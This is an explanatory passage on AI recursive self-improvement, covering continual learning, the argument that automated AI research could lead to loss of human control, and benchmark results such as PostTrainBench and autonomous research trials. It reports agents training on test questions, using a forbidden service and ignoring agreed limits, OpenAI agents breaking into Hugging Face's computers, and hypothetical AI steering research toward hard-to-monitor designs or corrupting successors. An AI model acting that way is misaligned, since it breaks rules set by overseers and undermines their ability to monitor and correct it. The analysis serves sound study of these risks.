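Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, disagree. They propose that AI has a threshold like von Neumann's critical level of complexity, and that a system needs introspection to cross it. They use "introspection" to mean a program's ability to simulate its own operation from a description of itself.

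The mathematics comes from Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation. Let φ(e) stand for what a program e computes, and let f be any procedure that takes in a program and always produces another. The theorem guarantees that for some program e,

φ(e) ≃ φ(f(e)),

which means that e behaves exactly like the program that f makes out of it. This is how a program can refer to its own code without anyone supplying a copy. Zhang and colleagues choose an f with three stages. It simulates a program for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result (V) and modifies the program in response (M):

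f = M ∘ V ∘ simulate

They interpret the resulting program as one that simulates its own code, evaluates it and produces a changed version. The changed version can do the same, and so on.

Their *Introspection Threshold Conjecture* is that, within this formal model, a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this structure. They prove the narrower result that a finite, self-contained program that can deliberately change every part of itself must contain a description of its whole body and a means of reading it. They also prove that no procedure can determine in every case whether a change is an improvement. The theory doesn't guarantee that the changes will make the system more capable.

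Nobody has tested the conjecture on real models. Zhang and colleagues review experiments on what language models know about themselves, but say the review is not meant as a direct test. They find that models can partly predict what they will get right, that they detect their own errors unreliably, and that their gains from self-improvement level off after a few rounds. The threshold also has no numerical value, because there is no agreed measure of a model's complexity.

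Even if the conjecture is true, it may not apply to training successors. The proof concerns a self-contained program that changes all of itself, whereas an AI company's research also relies on chips, outside tests and usually people. A model also doesn't need a complete account of how it works to design a better training method. Zhang and colleagues allow that the self-description need not copy every weight literally. A company's training code and data arguably come close to the description they require, because running the code on the data again would produce a very similar model. A model that could read and edit both would have a usable description of how to make itself.

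### Where continual learning research stands

AI companies are trying to remove the limitation. According to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Google was investigating whether a model could keep learning after its training ended. Anthropic is also working on the problem.

The published results are more modest, and none of those described here shows a leading model getting steadily better at a job over months by changing its own weights. In February 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented Doc-to-LoRA, a method in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of extra weights for the main model, without a separate round of fine-tuning. A participant in the discussion of Byrnes's post cited it as evidence that language models are catching up. Byrnes called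 it a cool idea but did not count it as real continual learning. In the other 2026 experiments described earlier, small Qwen3 models learned twenty facts in a row, or three tasks.

People disagree about how large the remaining gap is. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that weight-based continual learning may be closer than most people assume. Models already have a vast memory in their weights and a large one in their contexts, but they lack a way to move material from the context to the weights. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that the field spent years on the wrong problems.

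A technical solution to continual learning might not reach products quickly. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, points out that many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a single model that stays the same. A company that released a constantly changing model would need new methods.

Patel expects continual learning to progress slowly. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. In a later essay, quoted by readers on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he predicted that companies would probably release something called continual learning in 2026, but that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. He compared it to learning from context, which GPT-3 did impressively in 2020 but which still has plenty of room to improve.

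### Whether AI researchers could invent it

Even if the critics are right that the best AI research requires continual learning, models with fixed weights might still be able to start recursive self-improvement. Continual learning is itself a problem in AI research, and early experiments on it can be small and easy to score. For example, a developer can teach a model a series of tasks and measure how much it learns and forgets. Models good enough to speed up this work could help produce successors that learn on the job. In that case, the lack of continual learning would delay recursive self-improvement but not prevent it.

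Byrnes expects that somebody will eventually invent real continual learning, through a new learning algorithm that changes the model's weights. The participant who argued with him thought AI systems might need such an algorithm before they could fully automate AI research.

AI systems may need continual learning in order to invent it. If continual learning depends on a deep new idea, and models with fixed weights can't develop deep new ideas, people will have to find it. AI systems could still write the code and run the tests, but the pace would depend on human insight, and researchers have worked on machine learning for decades without matching the way a child learns. If the solution mostly requires combining known methods and testing many variations, fixed models are much better placed to help.

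Solving continual learning could have large effects even if models never built their own successors. Patel points out that copies of a model could do different jobs and pool what they learned. He thinks such a system might soon become superintelligent in effect, without further improvement in its algorithms. In the later essay, he does not expect the first company that solves the problem to get far ahead, because its early version would be limited and competitors would soon copy it.

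Weak forms of continual learning might also lead gradually to strong ones. Much of what people now call continual learning amounts to an unlimited context, which lets a system remember more but doesn't give it deep new skills. The strong form would update all of a model's weights as it works, and teach it as much as reinforcement learning does without damaging its other abilities. A company might begin with better memory files, then use them to train small sets of extra weights, and later let the system update more and more of the model, without any single step looking like a breakthrough. A system with the strong form could probably redesign its own architecture, which would bring it closer to Yudkowsky's seed AI. No one knows how far along this path a system would have to be before AI research sped up greatly.

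## The argument from superhuman AI research to rapid loss of control

Many researchers fear that if AI systems become better than people at AI research, whether with fixed weights or by learning as they work, people could quickly lose control of AI, perhaps before anyone realised that something had gone wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The definition covers cases in which AI systems actively undermine the controls on them and cases in which people passively give control away.

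Recent papers on automated AI research contain most of the parts of the argument, though rarely in one place. Put together, it goes like this:

1. An AI system becomes better than people at improving AI.
2. Machines then set the pace of AI progress, which becomes much faster.
3. Human understanding, company procedures and laws do not speed up by the same amount.
4. The system, or one of its successors, is misaligned, which means that it pursues aims other than those its developers intended.
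5. The ability that the systems have gained lets the misaligned one resist correction.
6. So people lose control before they can react.

Good's argument about successors covers only the first two steps. The system that starts the process need not be dangerous itself. It might have no skill at hacking or deception, as long as it can help build a successor that does.

### Why skill at AI research matters more than other skills

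A system that beats people at AI research can produce systems that beat them at other things, whereas a superhuman chess program can only win at chess. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It says that full automation of AI research, if nothing slowed it down, could rapidly extend AI's abilities to science and engineering, military strategy, manufacturing and cyber operations.

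In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes one way this could happen. She expects that the systems at the end of such a process could learn new skills, such as operating robots, mining and making semiconductors, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need.

AI could also take over AI research before most other work, according to Chan and colleagues. The work is digital and has many clear measures of success, and AI companies have unmatched data on how they do it and a strong commercial reason to automate it.

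### What "better than humans" has to mean

A system can have an advantage over a human researcher in the quality of its results, its speed, its cost, or the number of copies a company can run, and these advantages don't have to arrive together. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025) describes a METR test in which the models of the time did better than human experts on research tasks for the first two hours and then fell behind. The models were faster but couldn't keep improving their work as the experts did. A system as good as the best human researcher could also change little if a company could afford to run only ten copies. The estimate of millions of AI researchers described earlier assumes both expert quality and today's running costs.

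Cotra's definitions avoid weighing these advantages separately. She asks how progress would change if the people, or the machines, suddenly disappeared. Let P be the normal pace of progress, P(AI) the pace with the people gone, and P(human) the pace with the AI systems gone. Her three milestones are then

adequacy: P(AI) > 0

parity: P(AI) > P(human)

supremacy: P(AI) > P

Farming has not reached even adequacy, because tractors raise harvests enormously but still need people to run them. Chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner slows the best programs down without improving their play. Cotra's definition of full automation is a little beyond parity. It requires that the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25 percent.

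She thinks that AI research is close to adequacy and may conceivably have passed it, though nobody would bother to test this by handing research to systems that could barely do it. She guesses that parity might come a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy up to a year after that. She also warns that changing the definition can double or triple the forecast time for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. Two people who disagree about when AI will be "better than humans" at research may have different milestones in mind.

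Parity is not enough for machines to set the pace. At that point people would probably still be better at many important subtasks, and the machines would have to wait for them. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, explain the consequence with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI does a share *p* of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

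1 ÷ (1 − p).

Automating 90 percent of the work makes it 10 times faster, and automating 99 percent makes it 100 times faster. The last tasks that people still do therefore slow a company the most. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, cite an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. They expect competition to push companies to automate the remaining human tasks, including decisions about what to research and what to release. But by the same formula, a company that keeps even a few slow human decisions in the process greatly limits its speed.

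### Why a faster pace could be dangerous

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives four reasons why recursive self-improvement might be extremely dangerous. They take up a single paragraph of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which is mainly about the mathematics of growth.

He expects the process to speed up the sources of risk more than the work that reduces it. AI abilities would advance faster relative to technical safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's capacity to understand and respond. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. In computer security, by contrast, attack and defence could both move at machine speed.

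A single misaligned system could also deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it. At present, a model with bad aims is one faulty product, but a model that builds its successors could pass its aims on to them.

Ord's other two reasons concern the size of the gaps between successive models and between rivals. If progress became ten times faster and a company still released a model every four months, each release would contain forty months of progress at today's pace. Society would have no chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate power, because hardly any such systems would exist. A rival three months behind the leader would likewise be thirty months behind at today's pace, which makes a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

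Of these dangers, only the corruption of successors requires a misaligned system. The others could arise even if every AI did exactly what its developer wanted. For example, a winner-take-all race might end with most people losing control to a company or a government.

Chan and colleagues add that as people in the laboratory do less of the research, they could lose both the opportunities and the expertise to find and fix faults. An engineer who no longer writes training code doesn't come across the odd results that would have made her suspicious, and after a few years she may not recognise them as odd if someone shows them to her. Toner and colleagues expect automated research to produce fewer results that people can read, and to leave people less time to read them. Pistillo and colleagues point out that oversight also becomes harder as the delegated work becomes more abstract. A reviewer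 can check whether an AI carried out an experiment as asked, but if the AI chooses the research programme, the reviewer has to judge whether the choice was a good one and why the AI made it.

AI companies accept much of this account. Pistillo and colleagues quote OpenAI's warning that careless self-improvement could leave people "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand". These companies benefit from making their technology sound powerful, but the warning also gives regulators a reason to restrict them.

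### Where the argument could fail

Fast progress alone would not necessarily end human control. If every system in the series stopped when its developers told it to, people could still stop the process after a year of very fast progress, though they would have a lot to catch up on. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, similarly says that self-improvement is not dangerous by itself. The scenario researchers fear combines rogue agents with a lack of human control. People might still lose control in a broader sense. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that AI could disrupt things people depend on, such as a reliable food supply, so badly that people lose control of them without any AI gaining it.

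If AI is misaligned but improves slowly, people have time to correct it. When each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a misaligned one will probably make some clumsy attempts before a successful one. When OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, people found out and investigated. But time helps only if people can detect the misalignment, and according to Pistillo and colleagues, standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had misaligned on purpose. They conclude that the danger does not depend on an intelligence explosion and could begin today. Their argument therefore relies less on forecasts about growth, but it is a different argument from the one about speed.

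The argument assumes that the systems would be misaligned. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises an argument by Dung, who expects people to build misaligned AI because aligning advanced models is an extremely difficult technical problem. No company claims to have solved it. Still, a developer could produce a well-behaved system without a method that guarantees one. The misalignment also has to be of a kind that could lead to loss of control. A model that flatters its users, for example, has an aim its developers didn't intend, but no obvious reason to resist being retrained.

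The usual reason for expecting resistance is that more resources, more freedom and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept this as a possible mechanism that requires no hostility towards people, but say it doesn't follow that every capable AI must seek power. They also examine the idea that AI's abilities will outgrow human control. They write the gap at time *t* as

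G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI stands for what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and C_control for the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, monitor and interrupt them. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, the gap widens. But a widening gap doesn't prove that people have lost control, because the safeguards may have started with a margin to spare, and a gap that stays the same may already be unsafe. Nobody has a scale for measuring either quantity, so nobody can say when the margin would run out. The claim that safety is falling behind is therefore weaker than the claim that control will be lost.

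Some versions of the argument avoid this difficulty by assuming a system so intelligent that people couldn't restrain it. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, says that a superintelligence could by definition outwit people, but that sceptics will reply that arguments "by definition" may assume their conclusion. He also suggests that people might be able to reverse course but not want to, because the benefits of cheap superintelligence would be hard to give up.

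Pistillo and colleagues give a more concrete account, in which the AI doesn't have to defeat anyone. If a company already lets it make research decisions, the AI could favour designs that are hard to monitor, approve safety experiments that waste resources, use computing power to improve its own hacking, or authorise the use of other systems without adequate safeguards. Each of these would look like an ordinary management decision. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that people still set the overall direction at AI companies and make the most consequential decisions about training and release.

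Because the conclusion depends on several premises, confidence in each of them can still leave it fairly unlikely. If each of the five had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, all five together would have a chance of

0.7⁵ ≈ 17 percent.

These numbers are illustrative, but a risk of that size would be intolerable in any other industry. The calculation also leaves out other routes to the same outcome, such as a company gradually handing over control to systems that are no better than its staff.

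### Objections and replies

One objection is that AI would speed up safety research too. The millions of copies that improve AI's abilities could also look for misalignment, design better tests and watch one another. Chan and colleagues accept that this could help, and cite a case in which AI systems working autonomously found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts did.

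Cotra replies on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people would have to decide how far to trust the results. Checking everything would slow the work down, but if they don't, they give the AI systems the power to take over. She thinks a crucial step is finding an arrangement that makes the outputs trustworthy. The host, Rob Wiblin, adds that AI companies say they will redirect AI labour to safety when the time comes, but that none had committed to a particular fraction by their October 2025 interview. During a race, a company might find it very hard to take half its AI researchers off the next model.

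The dilemma is less severe for results that are easier to check than to find. If an AI claims that another model has a hidden flaw and supplies an input that triggers it, a person can test the claim by running the input. But a company would need assurance that a model has no hidden flaws before giving it more authority, and that is much harder to check. Automated safety research therefore seems most promising early on, while the systems doing it are too weak to deceive their supervisors reliably.

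Another objection is that *ability may stay narrow*. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it became superhuman in general, which would give society more time. Automated AI research could produce systems that are much better at programming than at biology, because an agent can test a change to a program within minutes but may have to wait for slow, noisy and expensive experiments in biology.

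Cotra would answer that better AI researchers can work on reducing the narrowness by finding methods that learn from less data. It is also unclear how reassuring narrowness should be, since programming, hacking and knowledge of how to train AI are the skills a system would need to interfere with its own training and monitoring. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise say that control can become inadequate even if AI doesn't surpass people in every domain. But a narrow system is less likely to be able to manage for long without human help.

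The third objection is that *the physical world is slow*. Even generally superhuman AI would have to wait for experiments, specialised materials and regulators. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes the related argument that the outside world limits the speed of AI development itself. A self-driving car or a booking agent has to fail in real conditions before its developers can learn from the failures. Collecting those failures takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects while the system improves.

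Cotra thinks the delay could be short. Mogensen and Stockton report in *Beyond benchmarks* that she expects AI to outperform the best human experts at all remote work by the early 2030s, and thinks automation of the physical world could follow within a year or two. The second forecast is about building and running an enormous number of machines, and there is much less evidence for it than for forecasts about software.

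Building factories and other physical infrastructure is slow, which is a good reason to doubt a sudden extinction but a much weaker reason to expect that a company will keep control of its own models. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra says that AI systems would seem to need self-sufficiency, the ability to keep themselves running without people, before they could cause complete human extinction. She calls self-sufficiency a late milestone, though she thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Until then, the people who run power stations and chip factories would have some leverage. But an AI doesn't need a factory to corrupt a training run or copy itself to other computers.

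### What AI researchers say

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 25 agreed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven interviewees worked at leading AI companies and four had previously done so. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profit organisations. Ten interviewees were found through personal contacts and recommendations, and others through published papers and conference workshops.

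Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen said it would amplify other risks, and 17 said AI could develop faster than people could understand or control it. Six raised the concentration of power. Two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

Sixteen of the 25 expressed scepticism about explosive growth, usually for technical reasons such as limited computing power. At least 11 of the 20 who saw a severe risk therefore also doubted an explosion, so seeing a severe risk is not the same as agreeing with the six-step argument. One researcher at an AI company objected to treating self-improvement as something that would suddenly start working one day, and expected the change to be gradual and visible.

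Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Many in both groups thought that coming up with good research ideas would be harder to automate than carrying them out. Field and colleagues report several explanations for the divide. Company researchers had seen earlier objections proved wrong. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies need to impress investors. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where talking about an intelligence explosion could make someone look like a crackpot.

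They also disagreed about what to do. Some favoured "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if a system crossed them. Others thought a limit precise enough to enforce would no longer match the danger it was meant to prevent. Almost all favoured more transparency. Half of the 20 who gave a clear view expected companies to keep their best research models for internal use, where outsiders would find it hard to see what was happening.

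The sample was small and not random, and one person devised the categories for the answers. Claude, which is made by a company with a stake in the question, helped sort the researchers' positions. The interviews also predate the rapid growth of AI-led research in 2026, which may have changed some of their views.

The participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe also tended to fall into two groups, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and the other expecting a much earlier plateau. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the dispute, because the groups make different assumptions about how AI research works. If AI starts writing nearly all of a company's code, for example, one group can take it as the beginning of an acceleration, and the other can reply that writing code was never the hard part of AI research.

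## What models with fixed weights have done in AI research

Models with fixed weights have written complete research papers, trained other models and sped up the code used to train AI systems. These models do best when a program can score each attempt, and worst when they have to judge whether a line of research is worth pursuing.

### Searching for faster training code

AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, made a routine in Gemini's training 23 percent faster. Its language models propose changes to a program, and the system tests each new version automatically and builds on those that score well. The language models were versions of Gemini, so Gemini models helped to train later ones. People chose the routine and the way to score it.

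In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy described a much smaller search of this kind, which he called autoresearch. A coding agent edits the program that trains a small language model, runs the training, and keeps the change if the result improves. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, which trained 11 percent faster. The speedup on the larger model is the more useful result, because it shows that the agent had not just found quirks of the smaller one.

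About 97 percent of the attempts failed, but this matters little when an agent can try about 15 ideas an hour and a program rejects the bad ones. The successful ideas were modest. The website Garry's List reproduces Karpathy's chart of a different run, in which the agent kept 15 changes out of 83 experiments. Most of these adjusted a setting, for example by halving the amount of text the model processes between updates to its weights, or by changing the size of some of those updates. Each new experiment started from code that already contained the earlier successful changes, so the agent did not need to remember them.

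Agents have improved quickly at this kind of search. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2025 test on the training code for a model like GPT-2, in which the best agents, even with hints, achieved only 46 percent of the speedup that people had found. In May 2026 the company Prime Intellect reported that its agents had beaten the human baseline on similar code, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The two tests had different designs, so they don't give an exact rate of progress. Anthropic also found fast improvement in its own test, where Claude's average speedup of some training code rose from threefold to 52-fold in a year.

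Other developers have used this method on the harness. In July 2026, the AI company Weco announced a system called AIDE² as "the first evidence of recursive self-improvement". The system changes the tools and instructions that an automated experiment loop uses, and an outer loop keeps the changes that score better on separate benchmarks. These improvements to the research tool last, but finding them still depends on having a benchmark to score against.

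### Training another model

Building a better model takes more than a faster program, and PostTrainBench, a benchmark by Rank and colleagues, tests more of that work. It gives an agent one of four small models that have only been pre-trained, and ten hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. The agent has to improve the model's score on one of seven tests, which cover mathematics, science, programming, using software functions, creative writing and health advice. This makes 28 combinations of model and test. The agent gets no starting code or training data, but it can search the web and choose any training method. It may not train on the test questions or hand in a different model. A language model checks for violations, and a run that breaks either rule receives the original model's score.

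Rank and colleagues combine the seven tests into one average, in which the weight of each test is proportional to

1 ÷ (official score − untrained score).

The official score is that of the version of the same small model that its developer trained and released. The formula gives more weight to tests on which even professional post-training achieves little. A point on AIME, a hard mathematics contest, counts about three times as much as a point on function calling, which tests whether a model can write a correct instruction to another program.

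The best agent in the March 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2 percent. The untrained models scored 7.5 percent and the official versions 51.1 percent. But an untrained model scored 18.1 percent when it saw a few worked examples before each question. Much of the agents' gain therefore came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. Rank and colleagues expect that this alone could bring scores to around 30 percent, and that much higher scores will require harder methods such as reinforcement learning.

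AI agents sometimes train a model to score higher on a single test than the developer's own version. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89 percent on function calling, compared with 67 percent for Google's version. But the agent only had to improve performance on this one test, while Google wanted a model that was good at many things. In some runs, the agent also included the test's questions in the training data for three of the four small models, apparently because the public copy of the questions is labeled "train". On creative writing, the best agents reached about 10 percent, compared with 70 for the official versions.

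An agent can learn a lot within one run without any change to its weights. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B at programming. It found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove test questions, and started training on 203,000 examples. Training hit a time limit after almost six hours, with less than half of it done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and tried again, then found that a missing file was stopping the new model from loading and fixed the problem. Gemma's score rose from zero to 37 percent, after nine hours and about $5 of model use.

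The agents were less inventive in their choice of method. All of them relied mainly on fine-tuning the model on examples of good answers, and only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. Overall, the agents put most of their effort into cleaning data and adjusting settings. Many stopped well before the ten hours were up. Rank and colleagues tried giving them 20 hours, but abandoned this because agents often stopped within the first ten.

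Scores have risen a good deal since. The later conference abstract of *PostTrainBench* gives 27.9 percent for the best agent. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper on a new method for such agents, also tested newer models in their ordinary harnesses on one of the four small models, Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5 percent, with 4.5 for the untrained model and 44.8 for the official version. It therefore closed

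(36.5 − 4.5) ÷ (44.8 − 4.5) ≈ 79 percent

of the gap. By the same calculation, Opus 4.6 had closed 36 percent, but over all four small models, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the official version at function calling and came close on science and health advice. It was still far behind on creative writing, with 14 percent against 49.

Some of the recent progress comes from changes to the agent's workflow rather than from better models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that raised scores this way. One keeps a tree of the datasets it has tried and a memory of what worked, and another has the agent plan, train and evaluate in separate steps. The harness also had a large effect in the original test, where GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 percent in the harness OpenAI built for it and 7.7 percent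 in a general one, about the same as the untrained models. RSI-Dojo instead generates many post-training tasks and records agents working through them, so that developers can train the skill into a model's weights.

### Six days on an open question

PostTrainBench specifies what the agent should improve and how the improvement will be measured. Researchers often have to work out both themselves. To test agents without a fixed score, Kirgis and colleagues used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave an agent the main question from each paper and asked each paper's original authors to review the result as they would any submission.

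The first question was whether developers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by adjusting the weights. The second was how to raise an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate because the data have changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credits for renting chips, and full access to the web. It could send drafts to several AI reviewers.

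The original authors rejected both papers, giving the personality paper a 2 and the alarm paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The agents did the engineering very well. They reviewed the literature, rented and repaired computing equipment, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. People stepped in to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

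The agents also started with good ideas. Both sets of authors said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ones. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. The personality agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The alarm agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that no alarm of the kind it had been looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

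The AI reviewers found many of the same faults. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims until the papers were honest but contained little of substance. They rarely started again with a fresh copy that had no record of the failed attempts, though they could have. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

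Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, to check whether the first harness had caused the poor results. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget and spent all $3,000 in just over two days. It found a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial ones, but its main experiments were again too small and it produced nothing new. The researchers also asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to study the pilot runs and improve the harness. It made sweeping changes based on a single run, and none seemed to fix the main problems.

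This is a small study, and its design probably makes the agents look somewhat worse than they are. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. No human newcomer tried to answer the questions in six days, so we don't know how well a capable person would have done. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence, but they publish the reviews, which are detailed and hard to dismiss as prejudice. The results are good evidence that mid-2026 agents could not reliably carry out an open-ended project alone, but weaker evidence about how useful such agents are to a researcher who checks on them every day.

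### What the companies measure

AI companies can observe this kind of daily use, but they collect the figures themselves and choose which ones to publish. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it is measured in lines of code, regardless of their quality.

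Anthropic also sorts employees' sessions with Claude by difficulty. In the hardest category, open-ended problems with no clear specification, Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges success. In one of these sessions, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the fault to a single obscure setting in about two hours, which would have taken an engineer two or three days. Finding the cause took skill, but it was easy to confirm because the crashes stopped. A problem that Anthropic classes as open-ended can therefore have a much clearer solution than the questions Kirgis and colleagues set.

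The company's most impressive example is a safety project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The lowest reference point, the floor, is how well the weak model does by itself. The ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. The score is then

(result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor).

Two human researchers scored 23 percent after about a week. A group of Claude agents scored 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. The comparison isn't quite fair, because two people working ordinary hours put in about 80 hours together in a week. People had also chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to the large models Anthropic sells. Even so, the agents did more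 than tune a few settings. The result suggests that agents can do original work when somebody has already defined a numerical measure of success.

Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had chosen badly and taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged which choice was better. The judge preferred Claude's choice 51 percent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64 percent of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The test shows that newer models are better at avoiding known mistakes, but not that they choose better than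 researchers in general.

By Anthropic's own measurement, AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision. Of the available figures, this one comes closest to showing whether a model can do the job, but it also depends most on how Anthropic divides its work into tasks and defines supervision.

OpenAI reports less independence for its "research intern", which can do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People had to step in at least once in more than half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research division were running for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked. OpenAI's breakdown of their output by type of work showed growth in coding, technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny part. Researchers might prefer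 to do the planning themselves, so the small share doesn't prove that agents can't do it.

OpenAI also says that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 at several levels of difficulty. But the writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in early 2026. The two claims may rest on different measurements. OpenAI's success rates come from an AI classifier and leave out every task whose outcome was uncertain, which could exclude a lot of open-ended research.

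METR, which is independent of the AI companies, gives models a set of software tasks and records how long each takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. According to Anthropic's summary of the results, the horizon rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in 2024 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview it was "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR can measure without new tasks. A company would want a researcher to succeed much more than half the time, and a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do the first 16 hours of any project. The two NeurIPS papers each took people months of work, so a model with a horizon of a day or two would probably fail to produce them, whatever the reason for its limit.

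In July 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. This is closer to actual self-improvement, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the models' capabilities and safety doesn't mention it. Without more detail, it is hard to tell whether Sol did a much larger version of the PostTrainBench task or mostly helped with code.

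| Case | What the AI improved | What lasted | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Code for training later Gemini models | Faster code | Chose the routine and the test |
| Autoresearch | Training code for a small model | About 20 changes to the code | Set the goal and the limits of the search |
| AIDE² | The harness of an experiment loop | New tools and instructions | Built the loop that tests each change |
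| PostTrainBench | The weights of small models | The trained models | Chose the models, tests and rules |
| Anthropic's supervision project | A method for training a stronger model | The method, though it transferred poorly to large models | Chose the problem and the scoring |
| The two NeurIPS questions | An answer to a research question | Code and a few minor findings | Set the question, fixed a bug, extended the deadline |
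| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | The weights of a smaller model | The trained model | Unclear |

### Whether the failures come from not learning

Models with fixed weights are already good at writing code, debugging it, running experiments and searching for a higher score. They are poor at deciding what evidence would settle a question and at noticing when a project needs a new approach. Some of these failures seem to come from a lack of continual learning, but most seem to come from poor judgement.

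PostTrainBench reports the clearest failure of memory. Two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that the rules forbade it to generate training data with a particular OpenAI service. About seven hours in, after several failed attempts at training, it used the service anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of its context. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment also ignored limits on length and exploration time that they had acknowledged at the start.

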